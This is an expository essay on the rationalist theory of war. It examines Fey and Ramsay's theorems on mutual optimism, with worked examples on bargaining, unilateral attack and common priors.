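Side 2 can recognise state 4 but cannot tell the other three apart. In those three, it puts its own chance at 4/7. Suppose that war costs each side 0.05 and the settlement is an even split. In states 1 to 3, side 1 expects at least 0.55 from war and side 2 expects about 0.52, so both fight. Yet side 1 wins only 3/7 of these wars and gets about 0.38 on average. It goes wrong because it considers state 2, the only one of the three in which it wins, possible in all three. (The paper has an arithmetic slip in side 2's condition for fighting, but the example still works.)

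Oddly, side 1 would do better if it ignored more. If it considered states 1, 2 and 3 all possible when in state 3, its sets would be nested. It would then put its chance of winning in state 3 at 3/7, too low for it to give up an even split, so the agreement to fight in all three states would no longer hold.

Geanakoplos introduced the nestedness condition in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first circulated in 1989) and interpreted it as a feature of memory. An agent with nested sets recalls reports in a fixed order, and never recalls a later one without all the earlier ones. Suppose instead that an agent receives two reports, remembers every good one and forgets every bad one. If only the first report is good, the agent thinks the second might be good too. If only the second is good, it thinks the same about the first. The sets of states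 it considers possible in these two cases overlap where both reports are good, but neither set contains the other. This is the pattern in states 1 to 3 above. Fey and Ramsay's result therefore does not hold in general when both sides ignore bad news and there are two pieces of news to ignore, although they suggest that it survives when both sides ignore bad news.

In another respect, Theorem 2's conditions are stronger than necessary. Geanakoplos had already found a condition weaker than nestedness that rules out bets when the agents' actions are common knowledge, although Fey and Ramsay describe the theorem's conditions as minimal. The averaging step works as long as the agent's sets can be given nonnegative weights so that, for each state in W, the weights of the sets containing it sum to one. Suppose an agent considers {1, 2} possible in state 1, {2, 3} in state 2 and {3, 1} in state 3.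 These sets are not nested, but giving each a weight of one half meets this condition. No such weights exist for the four-state example, because if the weights sum to one for state 1 and for state 3, they sum to at least two for state 2.

The assumption that war is public also matters more when agents reason badly. In another of Geanakoplos's examples, states a, b and c are equally likely, and agent 1 can take a bet that loses 2 in a or b and wins 3 in c. In a or c, agent 1 considers all three states possible and declines, since the bet loses 1/3 on average. In b, it considers only b and c possible and accepts, since the bet then seems to gain 1/2 on average. Agent 2 is always willing to bet, because it knows that agent 1 accepts only in b and loses there.

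Agent 1's sets are both nondeluded and nested, yet the bet takes place. Theorem 2 does not apply because the bet is not a public event. In state b, agent 1 thinks the state might be c, where it would have declined. If it noticed that it had accepted and asked itself in which states it would accept, it would realise that the state was b and refuse. So ruling out a fight, even between agents who ignore some information, requires that they draw the right conclusion from the fact that a fight is about to begin.

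### The hot line and the choice of assumptions

Fey and Ramsay illustrate their result with a "hot line" between two countries. If the countries have common knowledge that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. The theorem therefore concerns the time between a failed offer and the start of fighting, when the sides can still talk. The hot-line version goes slightly beyond the proof, which shows only that at least one side would rather settle in some of the states in which they were going to fight. In the other states, both might still want war until they had worked through the consequences, as the dice players did.

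The hot line helps explain why many bargaining models do end in war. Suppose that country A does not know whether country B is weak or tough. A makes a high demand that only a weak B would accept, and a refusal means war. If B refuses, A learns that B is tough and would now like to ask for less, but the model's rules prevent this. Fey and Ramsay accept that war can happen this way. They deny that mutual optimism causes it, because A no longer prefers war by the time it starts. They also doubt that real countries are bound so firmly by their first demand.

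They defend their assumptions as necessary for testing whether mutual optimism can cause war by itself, since such a test must rule out every other cause. In their model, either side can choose the settlement over war, so war occurs only if both sides prefer to fight. They say repeatedly that they do not expect every crisis to fit these assumptions.

To show why the terms of settlement must not depend on the sides' behaviour, they give an example in which each side is known to have an even chance of winning and war costs each of them c, which is less than 1/2. The first number in each pair is side 1's payoff:

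| | Side 2 stands firm | Side 2 negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 stands firm | War: 1/2 − c, 1/2 − c | 1, 0 |
| Side 1 negotiates | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Each side does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight, although neither is uncertain about anything. This is a good reason to exclude such cases from a test of optimism, but excluding them limits what the test can establish, because countries often stand firm to get better terms. The theorem shows that optimism cannot cause a war when either side can secure a settlement whose terms do not depend on its behaviour, but leaves open whether optimism can cause one by affecting what countries demand. Fey and Ramsay therefore go beyond what they prove when they conclude that scholars should look elsewhere for the causes of war, though they leave room for other explanations based on private information, as well as for shifts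 in power and indivisible prizes.

Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians should reconsider the First World War in light of their theorem. In one account, German leaders were confident of beating France and Russia. Another relies on the view of Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, that Germany should fight before Russia became stronger. The second account involves a commitment problem rather than mutual optimism, and Fey and Ramsay would give it priority because it is consistent with rational leaders. That is a reasonable way to choose between the accounts only if the 1914 crisis met the theorem's conditions, including that war required both sides' consent.

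Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that mutual optimism was a cause of the First World War. A country may want to fight because it cares greatly about the outcome, even if it doubts that it will win, so its rival cannot treat willingness to fight as a sign of strength. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but preferred war anyway, while German and French leaders welcomed their enemies' decisions to fight as a justification for their own offensive plans.

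Hidden resolve makes a rival's consent harder to interpret, but it cannot overturn Theorem 1 by itself. Fey and Ramsay's model, like Fearon's, represents resolve through the costs of war, and each side's costs can be private. As long as those costs are positive and either side can still secure the settlement, the two inequalities contradict each other regardless of why each side is willing to fight.

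## The view that optimism causes fights through bargaining

In Fey and Ramsay's 2007 model, nothing the two sides do in a crisis can change the terms of the settlement. Real rivals bargain over terms, and Slantchev and Tarar argued in 2011 that optimism leads to war through this bargaining. In their account, neither side wants war for its own sake, but an optimistic side makes an offer that its rival may find too low, and sometimes the rival fights.

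Slantchev and Tarar treat mutual optimism as only the start of an explanation of war, which also has to show what the two sides' beliefs lead them to do. They describe two kinds of behaviour. One is the risk-return trade-off, in which a side demands more than the strongest rival would accept because a weaker one would concede. The other is costly signalling, in which a side deliberately raises the danger of war to prove that it is confident of doing well in one.

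### The risk-return trade-off

Two countries, S and D, share a prize of size 1. S is satisfied with its current share, while D is dissatisfied, meaning it expects more from a war than it has now. S offers D a new share. They divide the prize that way if D accepts and fight if D refuses.

D wins a war with probability ph if it is strong and pw if it is weak. D knows which it is, but S knows only that D is strong with probability q. War costs the two sides cS and cD. D accepts any share worth at least as much to it as fighting, so S has only two offers to consider:

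- The safe offer is ph − cD. D accepts it whether strong or weak, and S keeps 1 − ph + cD.
- The low offer is pw − cD. A weak D accepts it, and S keeps 1 − pw + cD. A strong D refuses it, and S gets 1 − ph − cS from the war.

If D is weak, S gains ph − pw by making the low offer instead of the safe one. If D is strong, S loses cD + cS. A strong D gets ph − cD either way, so the whole cost of the war falls on S. S therefore prefers the low offer when (1 − q)(ph − pw) is greater than q(cD + cS), that is, when q is below

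k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS).

Suppose D wins with probability 0.75 if strong and 0.25 if weak, and that war costs each side 0.1. The safe offer is 0.65, the low offer is 0.15, and k is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

| Chance that D is strong (q) | S's average payoff from the safe offer | S's average payoff from the low offer | Chance of war if S makes the better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 10% |
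| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0% |

When q is 0.5, S accepts an even chance of war because the low offer raises its average payoff from 0.35 to 0.50. Neither S nor D has made a mistake. If S knew how strong D was, it would offer just enough to avoid a war.

Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when q is at most k, and D optimistic when D is strong. Under these definitions, war breaks out if and only if both sides are optimistic. A pessimistic S makes the safe offer, and a weak D accepts whatever S offers.

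### Consent, and regret after a refusal

Fey and Ramsay objected that in models like this one, D's refusal starts the war without S's consent. Slantchev and Tarar reply that war here is a mutual act, because either side could have prevented it. D could have accepted the offer, and S could have offered slightly more than 0.65, which no rational D would turn down. By making the low offer, S in effect chooses to stand firm.

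This is a weaker kind of consent than the no-war theorem requires, because S can avoid war only by conceding what a strong D would demand.

Fey and Ramsay's other objection, that S no longer prefers war by the time it starts, holds in this example. Once D refuses the offer of 0.15, S would rather give D 0.65 and keep 0.35 than fight and get 0.15 on average.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that this happens only because D has just two possible strengths. Suppose instead that D may win with probability 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and that S considers all three equally likely. S again does best by offering 0.15, which only the weakest D accepts. After a refusal, the two stronger kinds of D are equally likely. If S could then make one more, final offer, it would still be optimistic enough to risk a war by offering 0.40, which leaves it with 0.375 on average, rather than 0.65, which leaves it with 0.35.

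A refusal need not end S's optimism, as the example shows, but the example works only if D did not expect another offer. A weak D that expected to get 0.40 by refusing 0.15 would also refuse, so S would learn nothing from the refusal. S would still want to use the hot line that Fey and Ramsay describe, because an offer of 0.40 would prevent some of the wars.

In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) studied what happens when S, the side making offers, can make another after a refusal. In their model, S is unsure how much war would cost D, rather than how strong D is. They focus on cases where S would risk war if it had only one offer. When S can make a second offer and delay is not too costly, a D with low costs of war refuses both offers and the two sides fight. A D with high costs sometimes accepts the first offer and sometimes waits. As the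 cost of delay falls, both offers approach the one S would have made if it had only one chance. In another version, S can reopen talks after either answer, but D can attack immediately. The results are then the same as with a single offer. On this point, Fey and Ramsay's later work supports their critics, because wars of this kind can occur without a rule that stops S from making another offer.

### A hot line with no time limit

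Slantchev and Tarar also built a game in which S can always reopen talks. In each round S makes an offer, which D accepts or refuses. If D refuses, S decides whether to let the war begin or to keep talking. The current division stays in place during the talks, which can go on forever.

In every equilibrium of this game there is no war, and D never gets a larger share:

1. S prefers the current division to war, and it can keep that division by continuing to talk. So it never lets a war begin.
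2. D will not accept less than it already has.
3. S has no reason to offer more, because D cannot fight unless S allows it.

If D's current share is 0.10, a strong D keeps 0.10 forever, although it would expect 0.65 from a war. S may offer 0.10 and D may accept, or S may keep offering less and D may keep refusing. S would concede nothing even if it knew that D was strong, so its beliefs about D's strength make no difference.

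Slantchev and Tarar call this result "obviously substantively silly", because a country in D's position would attack. They use it to argue that the no-war theorem depends on the same unrealistic power to impose peace. They add that, with such power, the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war simply by declining to fight the insurgents.

A hot line does not have to give S a veto over war, so the game is an uncharitable reading of Fey and Ramsay's proposal. But in the 2013 model, where S can call back and D can attack immediately, war returns. More time to talk therefore does not produce the no-war result unless S can also stop D from attacking.

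The theorem also assumes that the terms of settlement don't depend on what the sides do. Slantchev and Tarar's (2010) *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”* keeps S's power to impose a settlement but gives S slightly better terms if it stands firm and D backs down. However small this advantage, S will stand firm if it is confident enough that D is weak, and if D turns out to be strong, they fight.

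But a small advantage justifies only a small risk. Suppose S would get 0.50 from the settlement and 0.15 from a war with a strong D. If standing firm would gain S 0.01 when D is not strong, S will stand firm only if the chance that D is strong is below 0.01/0.36, or about 3%. If the gain is 0.10, the limit rises to about 22%. The no-war result therefore weakens gradually as threats become more profitable.

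### Other ways of bargaining

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer can represent many longer negotiations, even though it is a crude picture of diplomacy. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, study a broad class of bargaining games in which only one side has private information and either side can always choose to fight. In equilibria where neither side randomises and chance plays no part in the bargaining, the outcome is one that a single offer could have produced, however many offers and messages the two sides exchange.

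This is because every kind of D that settles must get the same share. If stronger kinds got more, weaker kinds would imitate them. So D faces one set of terms, which it accepts if it is weak enough and otherwise rejects and goes to war. Fey and Kenkel also show that if S could choose the rules of bargaining, S could do no better than to make a single final offer. The hot-line game falls outside this result because D cannot fall back on fighting.

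However, the matching offer may be generous enough to prevent war altogether. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, let the sides exchange offers and counteroffers, and find peaceful equilibria as long as D is not too impatient. Slantchev and Tarar accept that, for this reason, mutual optimism will not always lead S to gamble. Leventoğlu (2023), in *Bargaining power in crisis bargaining*, finds that when one side can set the rules, the likelihood of war and how it comes about depend on the nature of the information problem. The risk-return trade-off thus shows that private knowledge or beliefs can lead rational rivals to fight, but it does not show that war is inevitable.

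### Fey and Ramsay's reply

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, still object to attributing the wars in this game to mutual optimism. They first argue that the claim is nearly a tautology, because S counts as optimistic when q is at most k, and k is defined as the point at which S starts making offers that risk war. In an earlier draft, they added that this S is optimistic about D accepting its offer, not about winning. They also doubt that D can be optimistic, since D knows its true chance of winning.

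One of their own definitions, an empty bargaining range, gives a fairer test because it does not refer to S's offer. In the worked example, S puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 − 0.5q, and a strong D puts its chance at 0.75. With combined costs of 0.2, the range is empty when the two chances add up to more than 1.2, so when q is below 0.6. S makes the low offer whenever q is below 0.71. War therefore follows whenever the range is empty, but it also occurs when q is between 0.6 and 0.71 and the range is not empty. If q is 0.7, S values war at 0.30 and a strong D values it at 0.65, so any division that gives D between 0.65 and 0.70 would satisfy both. S still takes a 70% risk of war to raise its average payoff from 0.35 to 0.36.

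Fey and Ramsay also point out that war becomes less likely as S grows more optimistic. In the table above, once S is willing to make the low offer, the chance of war equals the chance that D is strong, so it falls from 70% to 10% as S becomes surer that D is weak. If optimism explained war, one would expect the chance of war to rise.

Slantchev and Tarar have a partial answer to this. Both sides start from the same prior, so when S is confident that D is weak, D usually is weak. Greater confidence makes mutual optimism rarer, but the two sides still fight whenever S is optimistic and D is strong. Even so, the example does not support the common belief that more confident leaders start more wars. That would require S to be more confident than the evidence justifies.

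The reply also covers the case where D is uncertain too, because there is a tiny chance that S is slightly stronger than usual. A slightly stronger S will want to prove it by demanding a little more. If a weak D always gave in to the higher demand, an ordinary S would make it as well. To deter this, a weak D must sometimes refuse and fight. War can then occur even when D is weak, so mutual optimism is no longer necessary for war, even on Slantchev and Tarar's own definition. The proof assumes that D never attributes an unexpectedly high demand to an ordinary S.

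Fey and Ramsay report that the chance of a weak D fighting shrinks to zero as D's uncertainty does. So although the exact equivalence fails, nearly all wars still involve a strong D if D is only slightly uncertain. Their conclusion that the original game cannot approximate one in which both sides have private information is therefore too strong.

### When both sides are uncertain

The link between optimism and war is weaker when both sides are more uncertain. In another of Fey and Ramsay's models, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and neither knows which the other is. Suppose evenly matched sides each win half the time, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and war costs each side 0.05. A strong side then puts its chance of winning at 0.65, and a weak side puts its chance at 0.35.

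A weak S could satisfy a strong D only by keeping no more than 0.25 of the prize. If S demands just under 0.55 instead, a weak D will accept, and S's average payoff is at least 0.35 even if a strong D fights. So a weak S makes the larger demand, and a strong D fights. Their forecasts of their own chances of winning, 0.35 and 0.65, sum to exactly 1, so the two sides go to war even though they agree about who is likely to win. Slantchev and Tarar could still call this S optimistic, since it thinks a weak D is likely enough to justify the risk, but few people would call a country optimistic when it expects to lose.

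Fey and Ramsay also consider a case in which each side's strength is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Side 1's chance of winning is one half plus a quarter of its lead in strength, and war costs each side 0.1. The sides' own forecasts leave a bargaining range in all but the 2% of pairings where both are close to maximum strength. Yet about three-quarters of all pairings end in war in Fey and Ramsay's equilibrium. To show that it is stronger, each S demands more than a slightly weaker S would, and many kinds of D refuse.

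The same pressure can cause war between pessimists. Fey and Ramsay prove that, under the same assumption about how D reads unexpected demands, there is some chance of war whenever the strongest kind of D would rather fight than give up the whole prize. This is true even if every kind of S would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The risk of war arises because some kinds of S are stronger than others and want to prove it, and it doesn't require any of them to expect to do well.

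Uncertainty on both sides can also allow mutual optimism. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models two rounds of bargaining in which each side may be unsure of the other's capabilities or resolve. The stronger country may attack to crush its opponent and avoid making concessions later, hoping that the opponent cannot survive the first battle. The weaker country can be optimistic at the same time.

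### How far the dispute is about words

The disagreement is partly semantic, though Slantchev and Tarar deny this. They call the logic of the no-war theorem impeccable, and Fey and Ramsay accept that S risks war when q is below k. All four therefore agree that private information can lead rational rivals to fight over the terms of a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar consider this to be how mutual optimism works. Fey and Ramsay use the term only when both rivals' private information makes them expect to do well in a war, and they show that on several such definitions war and optimism often occur without each other.

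The rest of the disagreement is about what a country can do if it would rather not fight. A trader can decline a bet and keep what it has, but a country facing a dissatisfied rival may have to make concessions to be left alone. Traders and countries also differ in what they want to reveal. A trader with good information wants to look uninformed so that others will bet against it, but its willingness to bet suggests that it is informed. A strong country wants to look strong to get better terms, and a weak one can imitate it. A threat to fight is therefore weaker evidence of strength than an offer to bet is of good information.

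Slantchev and Tarar conclude from these differences that Aumann's theorem has no implications for the mutual optimism explanation of war. But S draws the kind of inference that the no-trade results rely on. When q is 0.5, S's naive estimate of the value of war is 0.40, but S knows that only a strong D would refuse the low offer, so it values the war it might have to fight at 0.15. It still makes the low offer, because half the time D is weak and accepts, and S keeps 0.85 without a fight.

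## When either side can start the fight alone

In their 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay drop the consent assumption that Slantchev and Tarar objected to. In their model, either side can start a war whatever the other does, and the settlement takes effect only if neither starts one. As before, the settlement's terms do not depend on how the two sides behave in the crisis.

### What a rival's restraint reveals

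An agent should judge a choice by the cases in which it makes a difference. If a fight needs both sides' consent, the agent's choice matters only when the rival is willing to fight. If either side can start the fight alone, an attack by the rival starts a war whatever the agent does, so the agent's choice matters only when the rival holds back.

Letting either side start the fight alone can reverse the decision that the same evidence supports. In the example with two hidden armies, a strong side 1 should take the even split if both sides must consent to the fight, because only a strong side 2 would agree. If either side can attack alone, a strong side 2 will attack anyway, so side 1's decision matters only when side 2 is weak. Side 1 should then decide as if side 2 were weak, which gives it a 0.90 chance of winning, and attack. A strong side 2 reasons in the same way and weak sides hold back,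 so three of the four combinations of armies end in war.

Side 1 still thinks side 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, but it can ignore the strong case when choosing. Fey and Ramsay compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. A bid matters only if it wins, so a bidder should bid as if everyone else had valued the item less.

### Two optimists who keep the peace

In Fey and Ramsay's first example, each side is one of three equally likely types, A, B or C, and knows only its own type. They illustrate the types with a new weapon such as poison gas. Type A has gas and can deliver it, type B has gas masks but no gas, and type C has neither. The table gives side 1's chance of winning.

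| | Side 2 is A | Side 2 is B | Side 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 is A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Side 1 is B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Side 1 is C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The settlement is an even split, and war costs each side less than 1/15 of the prize. A type is optimistic if, on its naive estimate, it prefers war to the settlement. Types A and B each put their chance of winning at 17/30 (about 0.57), so both are optimistic. Type C puts its chance at about 0.37 and is pessimistic.

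Yet only type A attacks. Given that, a rival that holds back must be B or C, which changes the estimates that matter:

| Type | Naive chance of winning | Chance if the rival holds back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.60 | Attack |
| B | 0.57 | 0.50 | Hold back |
| C | 0.37 | 0.50 | Hold back |

B is optimistic only because it does well against A. But A will attack whether or not B does, so B gains nothing by attacking first. Against the rivals that hold back, B would have an even chance of winning and would suffer the war's damage.

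The five of the nine pairings that include at least one A end in war. Two Bs keep the peace although both are optimistic, while A and C fight even though C is pessimistic. Mutual optimism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for war in this example. If war takes 0.05 from each side's payoff, A averages about 0.52 over all its pairings, B 0.55 and C 0.35, so B gains the most from war although it never starts one.

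In the game Fey and Ramsay (2019) study in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, side 1 chooses first, and side 2 chooses only if side 1 has held back. They prove that this equilibrium is then the only one. C never has more than an even chance of winning, so it holds back. A then gains by attacking, whatever rival As and Bs do, and since A attacks, B should hold back. If the two sides chose at the same time, there would also be an equilibrium in which everyone attacks, because neither side can prevent a war that its rival is about to start.

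### Two pessimists who fight

The second example has the same rules but different odds. Type C now has a weakness that both A and B can exploit, while A and B are evenly matched.

| | Side 2 is A | Side 2 is B | Side 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 is A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Side 1 is B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Side 1 is C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The naive estimates are 0.55 for A and B and 0.40 for C. If war lowers each side's payoff by between 0.05 and 0.15, no type is optimistic. One equilibrium is peaceful. If every rival holds back, restraint reveals nothing, so the naive estimates still apply and nobody wants to attack.

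In another equilibrium, A and B both attack and only C holds back. The choice made by a side of type A then matters only against a C, which it beats with probability 0.65. It therefore prefers attacking to the even split as long as war reduces its payoff by less than 0.15. The same is true of type B. There is peace only when both sides are C, which happens one time in nine, so the probability of war is 8/9.

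If the loss from war is 0.1, A and B average 0.45 in the second equilibrium and C averages 0.33. All three would get 0.50 in the peaceful equilibrium. As and Bs attack because they expect other As and Bs to attack, although attacking first brings no military advantage. An A that expects this loses nothing by attacking them too, and gains when the rival turns out to be a C.

How much suspicion it takes to make a side attack depends on the cost. Fey and Ramsay note another equilibrium, in which some types attack only some of the time. Their attack rate in that equilibrium is the threshold above which attacking becomes the better choice. At a cost of 0.1, A and B should attack if they expect rival As and Bs to attack more than three-quarters of the time. The threshold falls towards zero as the cost approaches 0.05 and rises towards one as it approaches 0.15.

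In this equilibrium, every type would do strictly worse by changing its choice, because it might be facing a C that holds back. The equilibrium in which everyone attacks, by contrast, relies on indifference.

### The general results

Both examples fit a broader model that keeps the states, common prior, partitions and payoffs of the no-war theorem but lets either side start a war. Fey and Ramsay prove two main theorems about equilibria in which neither side randomises.

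According to the first theorem, every such equilibrium has some chance of war if and only if at least one type of one side is optimistic. Complete peace can't be an equilibrium if some type is optimistic, because that type would learn nothing from its rival's restraint. It could therefore trust its naive estimate, and it would attack. If no type is optimistic, it is an equilibrium for everyone to settle, because anyone who did something else would get war, the settlement or a mixture of the two, and would not expect to gain.

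Under the theorem, an optimistic type makes war possible somewhere, but that type might not fight, as B shows. If no type is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists, but the two sides might not end up in it.

The second theorem states that mutual optimism is never necessary for war. Any equilibrium with war includes at least one state in which the sides fight and are not both optimistic. The proof again works by contradiction:

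1. Suppose that both sides are optimistic in every state in which war occurs.
2. Take one cell of side 1's partition that contains such a state. Side 1 prefers war on average across the whole cell.
3. Some states in that cell may be peaceful. Side 1 could have attacked in them and did not, so on average across the peaceful states it does not prefer war.
4. It must therefore prefer war on average across the cell's war states, and hence across all war states.
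5. The same is true of side 2. But, as in the proof of the no-war theorem, the two sides cannot both gain from war on average across the same states.

The third step is new because a side that holds back may not know whether its rival is about to attack. In a mutual-consent fight, both sides know when they are about to fight, so the war states make up whole cells.

Fey and Ramsay also claim that the second theorem still holds if the agents ignore some information, provided that what they consider possible is nondeluded and nested. An example with three equally likely states shows that this claim is too strong. In the example, war subtracts 0.05 from each side's payoff, and the settlement is an even split.

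| State | Side 1's chance of winning | States side 1 considers possible | States side 2 considers possible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | Peace |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1, 2 | 2 | War |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | Peace |

In state 2, side 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and side 2 puts its own at 0.70, so both are optimistic and attack. In states 1 and 3, each side's chance is even in the cases where its choice matters, so both hold back. War therefore occurs only when both sides are optimistic. Side 1 rules out state 3 only when the state is 2, but it fails to notice this and so still thinks the state might be 1. The proof fails because it reuses step 3, which works only if the agent considers the same states possible at every state in the cell.

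Another of their results shows that rivals may not avoid war by learning more. If both sides are optimistic and one then becomes fully informed, they will fight. A fully informed side attacks only when it will gain, which is when its rival will lose. Its restraint is therefore good news for an optimistic rival, who attacks. In the first example, suppose that side 1 can see side 2's type, and side 2 knows this. No type of side 1 gains by attacking a B, so a side 2 of type B learns nothing from side 1's restraint. Its naive estimate of 0.57 is now correct, and it attacks. Seven of the nine pairings now end in war, up from five. Sharing all information would help only if the sides could then adjust the terms.

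### What remains of the no-trade argument

In the no-trade theorem, either trader can block the trade. In a unilateral fight, either side can start a war, but neither can secure peace alone, so peace needs both sides' consent, as the trade does in the theorem. Each side's restraint implies that it prefers the settlement to war on average across the peaceful states. Adding up these preferences produces no contradiction, because the settlement is worth more to the two sides together than war.

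Across the five pairings that end in war in the first example, each side wins half the time, so both would do better on average by settling in all five. If war required both sides' consent, that would be enough to prevent at least some of these wars. But here either side can start a war alone, so a C that would gladly settle cannot stop an A from attacking. Peace is therefore no longer guaranteed, even though the agents share a prior and reason perfectly.

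This does not show that mutual optimism causes war. Fey and Ramsay compare war to a light in an office that two students share. The light may often be on when both are in, but if it is also on when only one is in, their joint presence does not explain it. The first example supports the comparison, because an A attacks whether or not its rival is optimistic. The second theorem alone gives weaker support, because it guarantees only that at least one state has war without mutual optimism. That state could be very rare, and mutual optimism could cause many wars without being necessary for all of them.

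The fixed settlement also causes some of the wars. An A would attack a C even if both knew each other's type, since a 0.9 chance of winning is worth far more than half the prize. If they could bargain, C would offer more than half and both would gain. So in the first example, the wars that show that mutual optimism is unnecessary for war are due to the fixed terms rather than private information. This objection applies less to the second example, because half of its eight warring pairings are evenly matched, and those sides would have kept the peace had they known it.

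When the terms are open to bargaining and strength varies continuously, Fey and Ramsay prove only that mutual optimism is unnecessary for war, insufficient for it, or both. Their proof relies on symmetry. The strongest kind of side 1 makes an offer that some kind of side 2 accepts. If both sides are optimistic, mutual optimism is not sufficient for war. If they are not, Fey and Ramsay swap the two sides' strengths. The sides are still not both optimistic, but side 2 is now the strongest kind and refuses side 1's offer. They fight, so mutual optimism is not necessary for war.

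Fey and Ramsay make more modest claims in the 2019 version, which they list without a journal. In the earlier paper, they concluded that mutual optimism is not a valid explanation for war and that the relationship between the two is "just coincidental". In the later one, they write that the relationship "may be" coincidental in some cases. They also drop the bargaining models and emphasise that war can occur when both sides are optimistic, when only one is, or when neither is.

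Debs argues that hidden resolve can sustain mutual optimism, and that leaders might claim to expect victory whatever their real reasons for fighting, because the claim protects their honour and motivates troops. Rivals should therefore discount such claims. If resolve matters enough, a rival's restraint also reveals little about its strength. A B could then rely on its naive estimate, and two Bs might fight after all. Mutual optimism would then predict war better, but it still wouldn't be necessary for war, because the second theorem allows each side's costs, and so its resolve, to be private.

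### Surprise attacks, broken contracts and refused deals

In these models, a side that is attacked does just as well as if it had attacked first. Sjöström (2024) describes a different danger, the Hobbesian trap, in which a country that wants only security attacks for fear that its opponent will strike first. Suppose that two sides are known to be evenly matched, war costs each of them 0.1, and a side that attacks alone raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55. Neither wants to attack a peaceful rival, because attacking would be worth 0.45, less than the 0.50 each gets from an even split. But if either side thinks the other is more likely than not to attack, it does better by attacking too. An agent can no longer ignore the cases in which its rival attacks, because holding back would lower its chance of winning the war.

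The right assumption for software agents depends on what each can do alone. For example, an agent can launch a cyberattack without the target's consent, and surprise probably helps, so the unilateral model applies with a first-strike advantage added. A contract is closer to the examples with a fixed settlement, because either agent can break it and the written terms hold while both comply. An agent considering a breach should therefore take into account what it can infer about the other agent from the fact that it is still complying.

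Which model applies depends on what happens after an agent refuses a deal. If both agents keep what they had, trade needs mutual consent and the no-trade theorem applies. If refusal leads to a costly dispute, either agent can start one by refusing, and the proposer faces the risk-return trade-off. A platform could make fighting require mutual consent by holding the disputed funds and dividing them by a preset rule unless both agents chose to contest the division.

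## The view that agents may start from different priors

In their proofs for both mutual-consent and unilateral fights, Fey and Ramsay average the two sides' forecasts over the same states, using the common prior as the weights for both. If the sides have different priors, they can agree to fight because their forecasts differ, even when neither hides its forecast.

Suppose both sides have tested the same new drone and seen the same results. Side 1 has always thought that such weapons favour its kind of army, and it puts its chance of winning at 0.70. Side 2 has always thought the opposite and puts its own chance at 0.65. Each knows the other's figure and the reasons for it. If fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.1, both prefer it to an even split. Side 2's willingness to fight does not make side 1 reconsider, because side 1 already knew that side 2 was confident and thinks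 it is mistaken. Fey and Ramsay accept that some pairs of priors may produce war in their model.

### Must rational agents share a prior?

Bayesian theory specifies how an agent should revise its probabilities but not what they should be at the start. Leonard Savage, who developed the view of probability as personal confidence, allowed that two reasonable people could see the same evidence and still disagree. Aumann generally supports the common prior, but *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) recounts his concession that it "is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach". Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, points out that economists are inconsistent in treating only utilities as personal, because Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person.

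Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) questions whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. A prior may only summarise what agents now believe about the world and each other, in which case there was no earlier stage at which they agreed. Or it may describe beliefs they actually held before they learned anything, a reading Gul considers "distinctively non-Bayesian". Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (1996) responds to this kind of doubt by characterising versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage.

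In a simple case like that of the two hidden armies, present beliefs are enough to show whether a common prior is possible. Side 1's ratio is the odds it would give that side 2 is strong if side 1 were itself strong, divided by the odds it would give if it were weak. Side 2's ratio is calculated the same way from its odds that side 1 is strong. If nobody is completely certain, a common prior can produce these beliefs exactly when the two ratios are equal.

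When all four combinations were equally likely, both ratios were 1. Suppose instead that side 2 thinks countries arm in response to each other. It puts the chance that side 1's army is strong at 0.8 if its own army is strong, and at 0.2 if its own is weak. These chances correspond to odds of 4 and 1/4, so side 2's ratio is 16. If side 1's ratio is still 1, the two sides have no common prior.

They can then knowingly bet against each other. Suppose side 1 pays side 2 $1 if the two armies match and receives $2 if they do not. Side 1 thinks a match has an even chance, so it expects to gain 50 cents whichever army it has. Side 2 thinks a match has an 80% chance and expects to gain 40 cents. Hellman proves constructively that such a bet exists in any finite model without a common prior. Hellman and Dov Samet also show that unless the information partitions have a special structure, beliefs that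 fit a common prior are rare, and slight changes to them can destroy the fit. The hidden armies lack that structure. A common prior is therefore a demanding assumption, and anyone who relies on it should justify it.

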